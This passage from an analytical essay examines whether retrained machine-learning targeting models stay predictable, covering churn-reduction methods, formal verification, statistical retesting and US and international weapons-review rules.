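The second case resembles CACE because a safety measure gave an ordinary command a consequence that the person giving it did not expect. After the Tornado was lost, the US Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the system could fire. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers brought to ready status, apparently as preparation. With the system in automatic mode, that order triggered an engagement. ARI reports that the director either did not know this would happen or did not remember it under pressure.

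These accidents show that readable rules are not enough to make a weapon predictable. They also count against Holland Michel's statement, in a UNIDIR press release, that autonomous systems are "unique" because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Nobody in the Patriot crew foresaw the second shoot-down either. ARI uses the case mainly to show that a person nominally in charge of a fast weapon may only be approving what the machine does.

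The Patriot's failures, however, were easier to explain and correct than a learned model's would be. Investigators could identify the classification criteria that were too broad. In the second accident, returning the launchers to ready status let the system fire, and an army can teach that to every crew. If a retrained model began to mistake Tornados for missiles, engineers might discover the error and still be unable to identify the parameters responsible. They would usually respond by retraining the model again.

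The Patriot is therefore good evidence that weapons without machine learning can also fail unpredictably, but it is weaker evidence against the worry about repeated updates.

### Human soldiers vary too

Armies don't apply the standard of step 5 to people. They routinely replace one soldier with another without repeating every test to check that the replacement would make the same decisions. The same soldier may also decide differently when tired or afraid. Stadelmann and colleagues cite decades of research in which even experts were overconfident and judged inconsistently under uncertainty. If armies can send such people to war, a few changed answers seem a weak reason to ban a model.

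Some writers argue that learning weapons may comply with the law of war better than people do. The 2020 Georgetown law article *Machine Learning Weapons* raises this possibility. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and is free from rage and fear. Because real soldiers are not like that, he expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law better than any human force has. The political theorists Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic objected in 2025 to his confidence in the technology.

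If Heller is right about the future, more civilians would die if armies refused to use such weapons. But his comparison with soldiers has to be made for a particular version of a weapon. A model that recognises ambulances better than soldiers do in March could be worse than them after an update in April. An army therefore could not show that one version outperforms soldiers and assume the same of every later version, though this sensitivity to training doesn't disprove Heller's forecast.

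Soldiers and models are hard to compare partly because they take in new information differently. An officer can tell a platoon that the enemy has started using white vans, and the soldiers will normally still recognise an ambulance. Fine-tuning a model on pictures of white vans may make it worse at recognising ambulances, because the training changes parameters that the model also uses to identify them.

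Drones that share a model can also all make the same mistake. Suppose 500 soldiers each meet an ambulance of an unfamiliar type, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly firing at it. About 10 will fire, and usually between 4 and 16. Now suppose 500 drones share one model, and 2 percent of the versions the army might have trained mistake this type of ambulance for a target. The expected number of attacks is again 10, but there is a 98 percent chance that no drone attacks and a 2 percent chance that all 500 do. Real drones would see the ambulances from different angles, so the result would be less extreme, but the risk would still be concentrated in a few bad versions.

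Running the same model version on every drone also has an advantage. Once an army discovers a fault, it can withdraw that version from all of them at once, which is much faster than training 500 soldiers out of a bad habit. Whether this outweighs the risk of every drone sharing the fault depends on how quickly somebody notices it, and a drone that has lost contact with its base can't report a mistake or receive a correction.

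### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

How much of the argument applies depends on the weapon, above all on how fast its surroundings change, whether there are civilians nearby and whether a person can check its output:

| Learned model used for | Change in conditions | Main danger from an update | Force of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending a ship against missiles | Usually slow | Missing a missile, or firing at a friendly aircraft | Weak: the navy can freeze the model and limit where it is used |
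| Finding tanks from a drone | Fast, as the enemy changes camouflage and vehicles | Mistaking a civilian vehicle for a tank | Moderate: depends on how quickly the army can test |
| Suggesting targets to analysts | Fast, across many regions | Changing which sites the analysts consider | Moderate: depends on whether the analysts have time to check |
| Selecting people to attack | Very fast, since dress and behaviour are ambiguous | Mistaking a civilian or a surrendering soldier for a fighter | Strong: a few changed answers can be unlawful killings |

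The argument mostly fails at step 3 for the ship's gun, because the navy seldom has to retrain the model. Learning could still make such a weapon worse than one with written rules, but not because of frequent updates.

For the drone that looks for tanks, steps 1 to 4 hold, and so does the modest form of step 5, that old tests are not enough. Whether the weapon is reliable then depends on how often an update harms an important group of decisions and how long the army needs to find out. No public source gives either figure. If the army can find out within days, it loses little by keeping the old version in service until then.

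When software suggests targets, an analyst can catch some of its mistakes, such as a school wrongly listed as a barracks. Omissions caused by an update are harder to notice. If the new version stops flagging a hospital next to a real target, nothing on the screen shows that the flag is missing.

The argument is strongest for weapons that select people. A rifle, a uniform or a raised hand may be all that separates a lawful target from a protected person, and fighters can change their clothes faster than an army can collect and label new pictures. Restricting where the weapon operates helps little if civilians live there. For these weapons, the risk of a bad update is reason enough not to rely on an updated model before testing it, even if most updates go well. A bad update could leave the average score unchanged, and the army would discover the fault only after the weapon had killed the wrong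 people.

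## Can engineers limit what an update changes?

Engineers can make an update change fewer decisions, and they can guarantee that certain decisions will not change. But the guarantees are narrow, and the broader methods tend to preserve the old model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

### Averaging several models

An army can train several copies of a model with different random seeds and average their scores. Suppose copy i gives an object the score

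scoreᵢ = correct score + b + eᵢ

Here b is an error that all copies share, because they learned from the same data, and eᵢ is a chance error that depends on the seed. If the chance errors are independent and each has variance σ², their average over n copies has variance σ²/n. The shared error b stays the same however many copies are averaged.

Averaging the scores of several copies of a model makes its answers more consistent, whether they are right or wrong. For example, a detector might report a tank when the score is above 0.5, and its copies might give a particular tank an average score of 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single copy misses this tank 27 percent of the time, and two copies disagree about it 40 percent of the time. Averaging 16 copies reduces the standard deviation to 0.025, so the average misses the tank less than 1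 percent of the time, and two such averages disagree less than 2 percent of the time. But if an error shared by all the copies lowers the tank's average score to 0.44, a single copy still finds it 27 percent of the time, while the 16-copy average almost never does.

Yan and colleagues measured the benefit on ImageNet in *Positive-Congruent Training*. When they retrained a small network, ResNet-18, with only a new seed, 6.44 percent of the test pictures were negative flips. When they compared two averages of 16 networks each, the figure was 1.70 percent, and the error rate fell from 30 to 26 percent. Negative flips kept falling as they added networks, even after accuracy had stopped improving. But the computer has to run all 16 networks on every picture, which is a lot of computation for a munition.

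*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models into a single model reduced negative flips as much as averaging their outputs did. The single model also took no more computation to run than any one of the originals. This probably works only if the models share a starting point, since Frankle and colleagues found that blending the weights of networks trained separately from the very start mostly produced networks that did no better than guessing.

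Averaging over seeds helps much less when the training data change, because new data change b for every copy. Prastalo and Jablonka compared models trained on different random samples of the same chemistry data. Averaging five networks trained on one sample did not reliably reduce churn, and neither did two related techniques. Across the nine data sets, the effects of these methods ranged from a 22 percent reduction to a 13 percent increase. Bagging, an older method that trains each copy on a different resample of the data, reduced churn by 40 to 54 percent on every data set when used with five copies, with no loss of accuracy.

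The researchers also trained two networks together on different resamples, with a penalty for disagreeing. On one data set this cut churn from 16.1 to 5.7 percent, but took about twice as much computation as one network. These methods address differences that arise by chance in sampling. If an army adds pictures from an ally's camera, nearly every resample will contain traces of that camera, and all the copies may learn the same shortcut.

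The closest military evidence is the radar study by Camus and colleagues, in which even averages of ten networks differed noticeably in how well they recognised one vehicle.

As with the two distance estimates, improving one member of a combination can make the whole less accurate. Sculley and colleagues warn that this can happen when the improved member's remaining errors overlap more with those of the other members. Suppose three detectors vote on 100 pictures. Each is wrong about ten, and no two are wrong about the same picture, so the majority is always right. After engineers retrain one detector, it makes only five mistakes, but all five are on pictures that another detector also gets wrong. The majority is now wrong about those five pictures.

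### Training the new model to agree with the old one

Engineers can instead keep a single model and train it to resemble its predecessor. Cormier and colleagues did this by changing the labels. Let y be +1 for a tank and −1 for anything else, and let f_old(x) be the old model's score for the training example x. The new model's target for x is then

αf_old(x) + (1 − α)y, if the old model was right about x

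εy, if it was wrong

where α and ε are settings between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a tank that the old model scored at 0.4 gets the target 0.7. If the old model missed the tank, the target is ε, which still points towards the right answer but less strongly than a full label would. A larger α reduces churn but also makes the new model less responsive to useful changes.

Cormier and colleagues also prepared the original model for updates that nobody had planned yet. They trained a chain of 30 models, each on a random 80 percent of the data with a few inputs removed, and pulled each model towards the one before. They then trained the release version, pulling it towards the last model in the chain.

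Yan and colleagues kept the labels and added a penalty for disagreement, a technique called distillation. Their new model minimises

L(θ) + λ Σ w(x) · ½‖s_new(x) − s_old(x)‖²

where L(θ) is the ordinary training error, s(x) is the list of raw scores a model gives to the possible classes, and λ sets the price of disagreement. The sum runs over the training pictures. The weight w(x) was 6 for pictures that the old model had classified correctly and 1 for the others, so most of the pressure to agree fell on correct answers.

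A calculation with one score shows the trade-off. Suppose that an object is a tank, so its score should be 1, but the old model scored it at 0.2 and missed it. If the new score s minimises (s − 1)² + w(s − 0.2)², then

s = (1 + 0.2w) / (1 + w)

With w = 1, the new score is 0.6, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so the update corrects the mistake. With w = 3, the score is only 0.4, so the mistake remains.

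The results on ImageNet show the same trade-off. The table gives percentages of the test pictures, first without the penalty and then with it. The repair figures follow from the reported error rates, because a new model's errors equal the old model's errors minus repairs plus negative flips.

| Difference between old and new model | Negative flips | Old mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 6.4 → 2.4 | 6.4 → 2.1 |
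| Larger network | 4.9 → 2.9 | 9.3 → 6.6 |
| More training pictures per class | 4.0 → 2.9 | 8.9 → 6.5 |
| Larger network and more pictures | 3.6 → 2.4 | 15.1 → 10.2 |
| Twice as many classes | 8.1 → 7.4 | 3.7 → 1.5 |

The penalty removed almost two thirds of the negative flips when only the seed changed, but 40 percent or less when the network or the data changed. With a larger network and more pictures, it prevented about one new mistake per 100 pictures but also blocked the repair of about five old ones. Giving extra weight to the old model's correct answers did not avoid this, presumably because the weights apply only to training pictures. A new picture has no label to show whether the old answer was right. When Yan and colleagues raised the weight w(x) for the correctly classified pictures from 6 to 21, negative flips rose to 6.9 percent, more than with no penalty.

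Limiting what an update changes is a poor choice for an army that is updating its model because the enemy has new camouflage, since the army wants to change the old answers. It makes more sense for an update that should leave most decisions alone, such as routine retraining on similar data.

Heinrich Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, showed that training with this kind of penalty is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. An army could therefore ask for an update that changes, say, no more than 1 percent of answers. But the limit applies to the average over all the data, and the update in the ambulance example would have met it. Engineers could give pictures of ambulances a larger w(x), but this protects only the kinds of object they think of in advance.

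Another option is to keep both models and choose between their answers. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) chooses by comparing the models' confidence, and reports less churn than with distillation or ensembles. The weapon's computer then has to run both models, and the old model's answer may still be chosen when it is confidently wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) instead tries to preserve the margins by which the old model's answers outscored the alternatives.

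Cormier and colleagues tested their method on web data, and Yan and colleagues used photographs of everyday objects, animals and plants. It is unclear how much these methods would help a military detector.

### Changing only part of the model

Changing only a few parameters limits which parts of the network an update alters, but not which inputs it affects.

Suppose engineers want to correct a single mistake by editing one layer. The layer receives a list of values x from the layer before and multiplies it by a table of weights W. For the misclassified picture, the incoming values are k, the layer's output is Wk, and the engineers would like it to be v. The smallest edit that achieves this is

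W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

For any other picture, with incoming values x, the layer's output then moves by

(v − Wk) × (k·x) / (k·k)

So the correction also affects every picture whose values overlap with k. If k = (1, 2, 0) for a camouflaged truck and x = (1, 1, 1) for an ambulance, then k·x is 3 and k·k is 5, so the ambulance receives 60 percent of the correction meant for the truck. A picture with the values (2, −1, 0) receives none of it, because its overlap with k is zero.

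Engineers can choose a different edit that leaves the model's output unchanged for a list of important pictures. This works only if k is not a combination of the values for those pictures. In a layer that receives 512 values, an edit can have no effect in at most 511 independent directions, and a few thousand varied pictures of ambulances could easily cover all 512. The edit also protects only the pictures on the list, so it may still change the output for an ambulance seen from a new angle.

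Small added modules work in a similar way. Engineers freeze W and train two thin tables, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the thin tables have a width of 8, the engineers train 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The module takes little storage, and removing it restores the old model exactly. While it is in place, it changes the layer's output for every input x unless BAx is zero. Training fewer numbers does not guarantee that fewer answers change, because a single number can matter more than thousands of others.

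Starting from the old weights does not solve the problem either. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the old model on additional data, and some negative flips remained. In another experiment, they fine-tuned two networks from the same pretrained weights to recognise animal and plant species, and 7.8 percent of the test pictures were negative flips. The language models fine-tuned on insecure code also started from the old weights.

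A partial update is guaranteed to leave the old model's answers unchanged when a reliable switch selects between complete models. Suppose an army fits half of its drones with a new camera. It can train a second model for the new camera, leave the first one alone, and use a fixed rule to pick the model by the camera's serial number. Drones with the old camera then run the same file as before on the same chip, so their answers to a given input can't change and the old tests still apply. Sculley and colleagues similarly recommend accepting the cost of a separate model for a new problem when the alternative is to add layers of corrections to an existing model.

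The switch has to rely on something the army knows without using a learned model, such as the camera, the theatre of operations or the type of aircraft. If the enemy starts using white vans in the middle of a campaign, all of these may stay the same, so the switch can't use them to separate the new conditions from the old.

### Fixed rules around a learned detector

An army can also leave the model free to change and limit what the weapon does with its output. For example, a drone might be able to fire only if all of the following hold:

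- the detector reports a tank
- the target is inside a marked area
- the mission clock shows less than one hour
- the drone has fired fewer than two shots

The last three conditions do not depend on the detector's parameters. No update to the detector can make the drone fire more than twice, outside the area or after the hour is up, provided that its navigation, its clock and the code for the rules work. Engineers can check this guarantee by reading a short program.

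The rules do not help distinguish a tank from a tractor inside the area, which was the detector's purpose. Because they can only withhold permission to fire, they also can't help if an update stops a ship's gun from recognising a missile it should shoot down.

Some rules depend on the model, so an update can change their effect even if their own code stays the same. A rule against firing within 200 metres of an ambulance works only if the system detects the ambulance. If it relies on the updated model for this, an update that makes the model worse at recognising ambulances also makes the rule fail more often. A minimum confidence score has the same weakness, because a change to the model can shift its scores, as happened with Goudemant and colleagues' ship detector.

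A rule that uses an independent measurement lies between these extremes. If a laser rangefinder helps measure an object's length, the rule can reject any "tank" that is only three metres long. This would catch a detector that has begun to mistake motorcycles for tanks, but not one that mistakes trucks of about the same length as a tank.

Engineers can also add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the system while it operates and raises an alarm when the system breaks a requirement. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that detecting a breach does not settle what to do about it. A monitor might detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but that doesn't determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Holding fire is the obvious response for a drone that hunts tanks, but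 if a gun defending a ship holds fire, the ship could be sunk.

Armed forces have funded or carried out some trials of this approach, though not with weapons that choose targets. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a research workshop, describes an underwater vehicle from a DARPA programme whose mission is to follow a pipe or cable along the seabed while avoiding obstacles. Neural networks interpret the sonar images, separate software plans the vehicle's behaviour, and monitors check the system as it runs. The X-62A's 2024 flights with safety-limit software are another example.

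The workshop report also describes a civilian test on a robot arm designed to catch space debris. Researchers deliberately introduced faults, and the monitors detected them. The physical tests showed that the real hardware could not meet some requirements that the system had seemed to meet in simulation. Fixed rules therefore need testing on the real system too, even if they are much easier to understand than the model.

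### Proving what a network will do

A test checks a sample of inputs. Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a range, which may contain infinitely many. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and the output

y = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

Engineers want to prove that y is never negative. Each unit's value is at most 1, so y ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't rule out a negative y. The verifier then considers two cases. If x is zero or more, the second unit is zero, so y is at least 0.5. If x is negative, the first unit is zero, and y is again at least 0.5. These cases cover every possible input, so y is never negative.

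Now suppose that an update changes the output to

y = 1.5 − 1.1 max(0, x) − 0.95 max(0, −x)

The old proof doesn't cover this network, because it was calculated with the old weights. If the update had raised the weight to 1.6 instead of 1.1, the statement would be false, since x = 1 would give −0.1. But the same split still works for the actual update, and the lower limits are now 0.4 and 0.55. Incremental verification saves the list of cases from the old proof and starts with it, so it doesn't repeat the calculation that failed.

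The saving matters because the number of cases can be enormous. If a network has 300 ReLU units, each either on or off, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of them by splitting into cases only where their estimates are too loose, but they may still need hundreds of cases to prove one statement about one picture.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool that verifies an updated network by reusing the list of splits from the original network's verification, leaving out those that had helped little. They tested it on networks with 300 to 9,508 units after rounding the parameters to 16 or 8 bits. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for networks that classify small images, and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu, a set of networks that help uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions.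 In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

For updates that change only the last layer, they also worked out how large a change the old list of cases can certainly handle. In simplified form, the condition is

size of the change in the weights ≤ m / η

where m is the smallest margin in the old proof and η is the largest size that the values entering the last layer can have. In the example, m is 0.5 and η is 1. The update changes the weights by 0.1 and 0.05, a combined size of about 0.11 (the square root of the summed squares), so the old cases are certain to work.

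The advantage disappears when the update is large. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by up to 2 percent, their tool was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting the proof afresh. With changes of 10 percent, it was slower on four of the five networks, because the old cases no longer suited the new network. Retraining from scratch usually changes the weights far more than that, so the old proof is unlikely to help.

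Later tools are faster, but for similar kinds of update. The tool in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first examines the cases most likely to contain a violation and stops as soon as it finds one. On rounded or lightly pruned networks with 512 to 6,756 units, average speed-ups over a fresh search ranged from 1.7 to 36 times. Most of the gain over Ugare's tool came where the statement was false, because both tools have to check every case when it is true. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) extended reuse to pruning that removes whole units, which older methods handled poorly because some of the saved cases refer to units that no longer exist.

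Results from 2026 are more modest and mostly concern repeated questions about one unchanged network. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, report speed-ups of up to 1.9 times. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied a faster but less exact kind of proof on networks with seven layers of 200 units. They found that in some settings, reusing proofs is very unlikely to save time. Their improved method was only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier one on average.

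For an army, the most useful thing to prove might be that the new version agrees with the old one. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that engineers have pruned and retrained, using a method that directly analyzes the difference between the two networks. In the small example, the new output is never more than 0.1 below the old one, so wherever the old output was above 0.1, the new one must be positive. The paper similarly proves agreement only where a network is confident enough, which lets the guarantee cover large parts of the input space instead of just the areas around a few chosen pictures. The guarantee excludes close calls, where updates change the most answers, and it would also certify agreement on confident mistakes.

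Engineers have applied formal verification in at least one defence project, to the sonar networks of the DARPA underwater vehicle. A targeting model is harder to verify because its images can be much larger. The image networks in the work of Ugare and Zhang classify pictures of at most 32 by 32 pixels, or about a thousand pixels, while a high-definition frame from a drone has two million.

Formal proof also has a limit that faster computers won't remove. For images, a proof usually establishes that no picture within a small distance of a given one, pixel by pixel, gets a different label. That covers slightly altered inputs, but not a different ambulance or the same ambulance from the other side, because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show an ambulance. Formal proof is therefore better suited to checking that rounding a finished network's weights for a drone's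 chip hasn't broken a specific property than to approving a model retrained for a new front.

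## How much must be tested again after an update, and what do the rules require?

Suppose an army will accept a detector only if it mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for targets. Testers show it *n* civilian vehicles, chosen independently, and it makes no mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, *n* has to be so large that a model with p = 0.001, which just misses the standard, would get through by luck at most 5 percent of the time:

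0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 2,995

In general, the number of trials needed is close to 3/p. If the army updates its model ten times a year and assumes that nothing it learned about one version applies to the next, it needs about 30,000 trials a year.

Even a good model can fail this test. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases is ten times better than the standard, but it has only a 74 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The chance that ten such versions in a row all pass is 5 percent. Testers can allow one failure if they raise the number of trials to about 4,740, or two if they raise it to about 6,300.

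Engineers can retrain a rejected version with a new random seed and submit it again, which improves their chance of eventually passing the test. A version that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A pass is therefore weak evidence of reliability unless the testers know how many versions the engineers tried.

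The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 frames of drone video are not. If the video shows 100 vehicles for 30 frames each, a model that gets one frame of a vehicle right will probably get the next one right too. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between results on the same vehicle. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 frames count as about 194 trials, so a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 65.

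If the standard has to hold for every kind of protected vehicle, the army needs 3,000 trials for each kind. A hundred trials with ambulances and no mistakes show only that the failure rate for ambulances is below 3 percent.

### Comparing versions on recorded data

Comparing the old and new versions on stored pictures takes much less work than flying 30,000 test sorties a year for one model, which no army will do. Suppose churn is 2 percent, meaning the two versions give different answers on 200 of 10,000 recorded cases. On the other 9,800 they give the same answer, so the update cannot have changed the number of errors there, and people need to label only the 200. If 130 of those are repairs and 70 are new mistakes, the error rate has fallen by 0.6 percentage points.

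The list of changed answers can also show that the updated model performs worse on a small group. If the update in the earlier ambulance example had changed only the minimum of 78 answers, 39 of them would have concerned ambulances. Ambulances made up 1 percent of the vehicles, so a reviewer who noticed that they accounted for half of the changes would know to check the model's answers on them.

Part of an earlier test can carry over in this way. Every mistake by the new version is either one that the old version also made or a negative flip, so

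p_new ≤ p_old + f

where f is the negative flip rate. Suppose earlier trials showed that p_old is below 1 in 1,000. If the testers now compare the versions on 3,000 fresh recordings and find no negative flips, f is also below 1 in 1,000, and p_new is below 2 in 1,000. (The confidence drops to 90 percent, because each of the two statements has a 5 percent chance of being wrong.) The number of cases is as large as before, but the computer does nearly all the work.

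If the army compares each version only with the one before, the limit rises with every update, because each update may add another 1 in 1,000. After ten updates it is 11 in 1,000. Comparing every version with the last fully tested one keeps the limit at 2 in 1,000, but more answers will have changed in each comparison, so people will have more to examine.

### Situations that the recordings lack

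Two versions can agree on all 10,000 stored pictures and still disagree about an ambulance with unfamiliar markings. If a share u of the cases in the field is of kinds missing from the recordings, and the model might get all of them wrong, the most that testers can conclude is

p_field ≤ (1 − u)p_recorded + u

If p_recorded is 1 in 1,000 and u is 1 percent, the limit is about 1.1 percent, or eleven times the standard. Adding recordings of familiar situations does not lower the limit.

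Testers can estimate u with the Good–Turing formula, which divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the total number of recorded cases. If 80 kinds of vehicle appear once each among 10,000 recordings, about 0.8 percent of further cases will be of a kind nobody has recorded. But the formula assumes that further cases come from the same source as the recordings. This assumption fails if the army moves to a new front or the enemy changes tactics because the old model worked.

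The recordings also depend on which version of the model was in use when they were made. If the old model influenced where the drones flew, the archive has few pictures of the places where it didn't send them. A new version that sends drones to those places will process scenes that nobody could have used to compare the two versions.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on testing such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets on their own, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. After a weapon's initial operational test, any further change to it must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must use the department's best methods, automated where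 feasible, and identify any new operating states.

The directive's rules never mention machine learning, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, interprets them as requiring a weapon to be tested again if its operating state changes, "for example, due to machine learning". Whether retraining creates a new operating state is debatable. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". In a rule-based weapon, that suggests conditions such as the Patriot's standby and ready, and retraining a detector adds no such condition. But the parameters θ are a vector, and if they are part of the system's status, every retraining produces a new state.

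The clause on "any further changes" covers a retrained model on either reading, so the Congressional Research Service is right that some testing has to follow. The directive leaves open how much. It sets no failure rate and no number of trials, and it does not define a critical safety feature. If the term means only things like the off switch and the limits on where the weapon may fire, a version that has stopped recognising ambulances could pass. (The 2012 edition called for regression testing by name, which means repeating earlier tests to see whether anything that worked has broken. The 2023 edition replaced this with the more general wording about the best available methods.)

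Apart from testing, most fully autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. A modified version needs new approval only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, enough to fall outside the scope of that approval. A model retrained on slightly different data has the same structure, mission and list of targets, so it would probably not need new approval. This criterion seems badly suited to learned models, because the size of a change in the data does not reliably predict how much the model's decisions will change.

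Several kinds of system need no senior approval, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. The directive may not cover software that only suggests targets to analysts, since it applies only to weapon systems. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but the waiver does not extend to the separate section on testing.

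The directive also treats fast updates as a safety measure. Before a weapon enters service, its developers must show they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and testers must confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This is sensible, but every quick fix also needs testing, and the directive has no rule for which requirement takes priority when there isn't time for both.

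The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that directs the Secretary of War to issue an updated version, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days, which ran out in early September. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. The 2023 edition still appears to be the latest public version. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable and asked the Pentagon in a letter (Gallego, 2026) how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary could manipulate a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians.

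One part of the memorandum could make updates safer. It directs departments to ensure that nobody, including a commercial supplier, can modify without prior approval an AI system that American forces depend on. If departments apply this rule to routine updates, a supplier could no longer replace a model in a military system without notice, and the Pentagon could keep the old version until it had tested the new one.

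### The Pentagon's testing guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is more informative about testing methods than the directive. Its explanation of why AI is hard to test comes close to an official statement of CACE. The reasons it lists include the "complex dependence of model output on training datasets", the large number of parameters, and how quickly developers change the systems. These factors make it hard for test teams to generalise from particular tests.

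The guidebook's main recommendation is to test repeatedly rather than once. Testers should join a project at the start and evaluate the model through each round of refinement, and validation of systems that learn should continue after they enter service. The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which so far work best on small networks and small changes.

Under this approach, testing a retrained model is one more step in a continuing evaluation. This suits the comparison of versions on recorded data, which an army can run whenever it retrains if it keeps its recordings, old models and labels in order. But a continuous process has no natural point at which somebody must decide whether to refuse a version. The guidebook is also only guidance for government test teams on how to test an update, so a commander who skips the test does not break a rule by ignoring the guidebook.

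### When is an updated model a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It does not define "new". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 explicitly requires legal reviews when the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews also covers weapons that a state modifies after they have passed a review.

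A military lawyer could reasonably argue that retraining should not count as a modification, because a review concerns a type of weapon and its normal use. Modern aircraft and missiles receive software changes all the time, and if each one counted as a new weapon, lawyers would either delay urgent repairs or approve everything without examining it. The rest of the law of war would still apply, so a commander would have to take precautions in each attack even if no one had reviewed the latest version.

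A learned weapon does part of the work that the law assigns to people. A lawyer reviewing a weapon that selects its own targets must ask whether it can recognise an ambulance, which is the soldier's job when the weapon is a rifle. The answer depends on θ. If the lawyers approved the weapon because it mistook fewer than 1 in 1,000 ambulances for targets, that approval has no factual basis for a version that nobody has tested on ambulances, even if every line of code is the same.

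A workable rule might therefore require a new legal review only when an update's effects call for one. Engineers would compare the two versions, and lawyers would review the weapon again only if the error rate for some protected group had risen above the figure they had relied on, or if nobody could tell whether it had. Most routine updates would then need no new legal opinion. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a state followed such a rule, because states seldom publish their reviews and many are not known to conduct any.

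Britain has ratified the protocol and conducts these reviews. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, requires the ministry to keep reviewing and testing whether AI systems perform within acceptable limits, particularly as they learn and change or move into new settings. This requirement, part of the policy's reliability principle, covers both retraining and distribution shift, which most such documents do not. But like the American directive, the principle sets no threshold at which an updated model needs a full new review.

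The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not settled how much must be tested again after an update. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block a decision. In 2019, the participants agreed on non-binding guiding principles that repeat the duty to review new weapons and call for risk assessments during design, testing and deployment. The principles don't specify when an updated model counts as a new weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the participants had by March 2026 considered both political declarations and regulation, and about 30 countries wanted a ban, which the US government did not support. There was still no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

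The most specific international text on updates is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued outside those talks in November 2023. It calls on states to ensure, through measures such as monitoring, that military AI that continuously learns or receives updates keeps its critical safety features. The wording closely follows Directive 3000.09 and is just as vague about what those features are. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding.

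### Pressure to update faster

Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that puts speed first. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on American defence legislation, quotes the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also aims to have the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. Switching to a new commercial model replaces the pretrained model itself, so earlier test results are an especially weak guide to the new version.

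The June memorandum continued in this direction, ordering a review of procurement to ensure "rapid onboarding" of advanced models from several suppliers. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), published in November, described a memo intended to reform the Pentagon's lengthy process for approving weapons that shoot down drones. Faster approval is not necessarily careless, since some of the delay in buying weapons has nothing to do with testing, and troops under attack from drones have good reason to want that delay removed.

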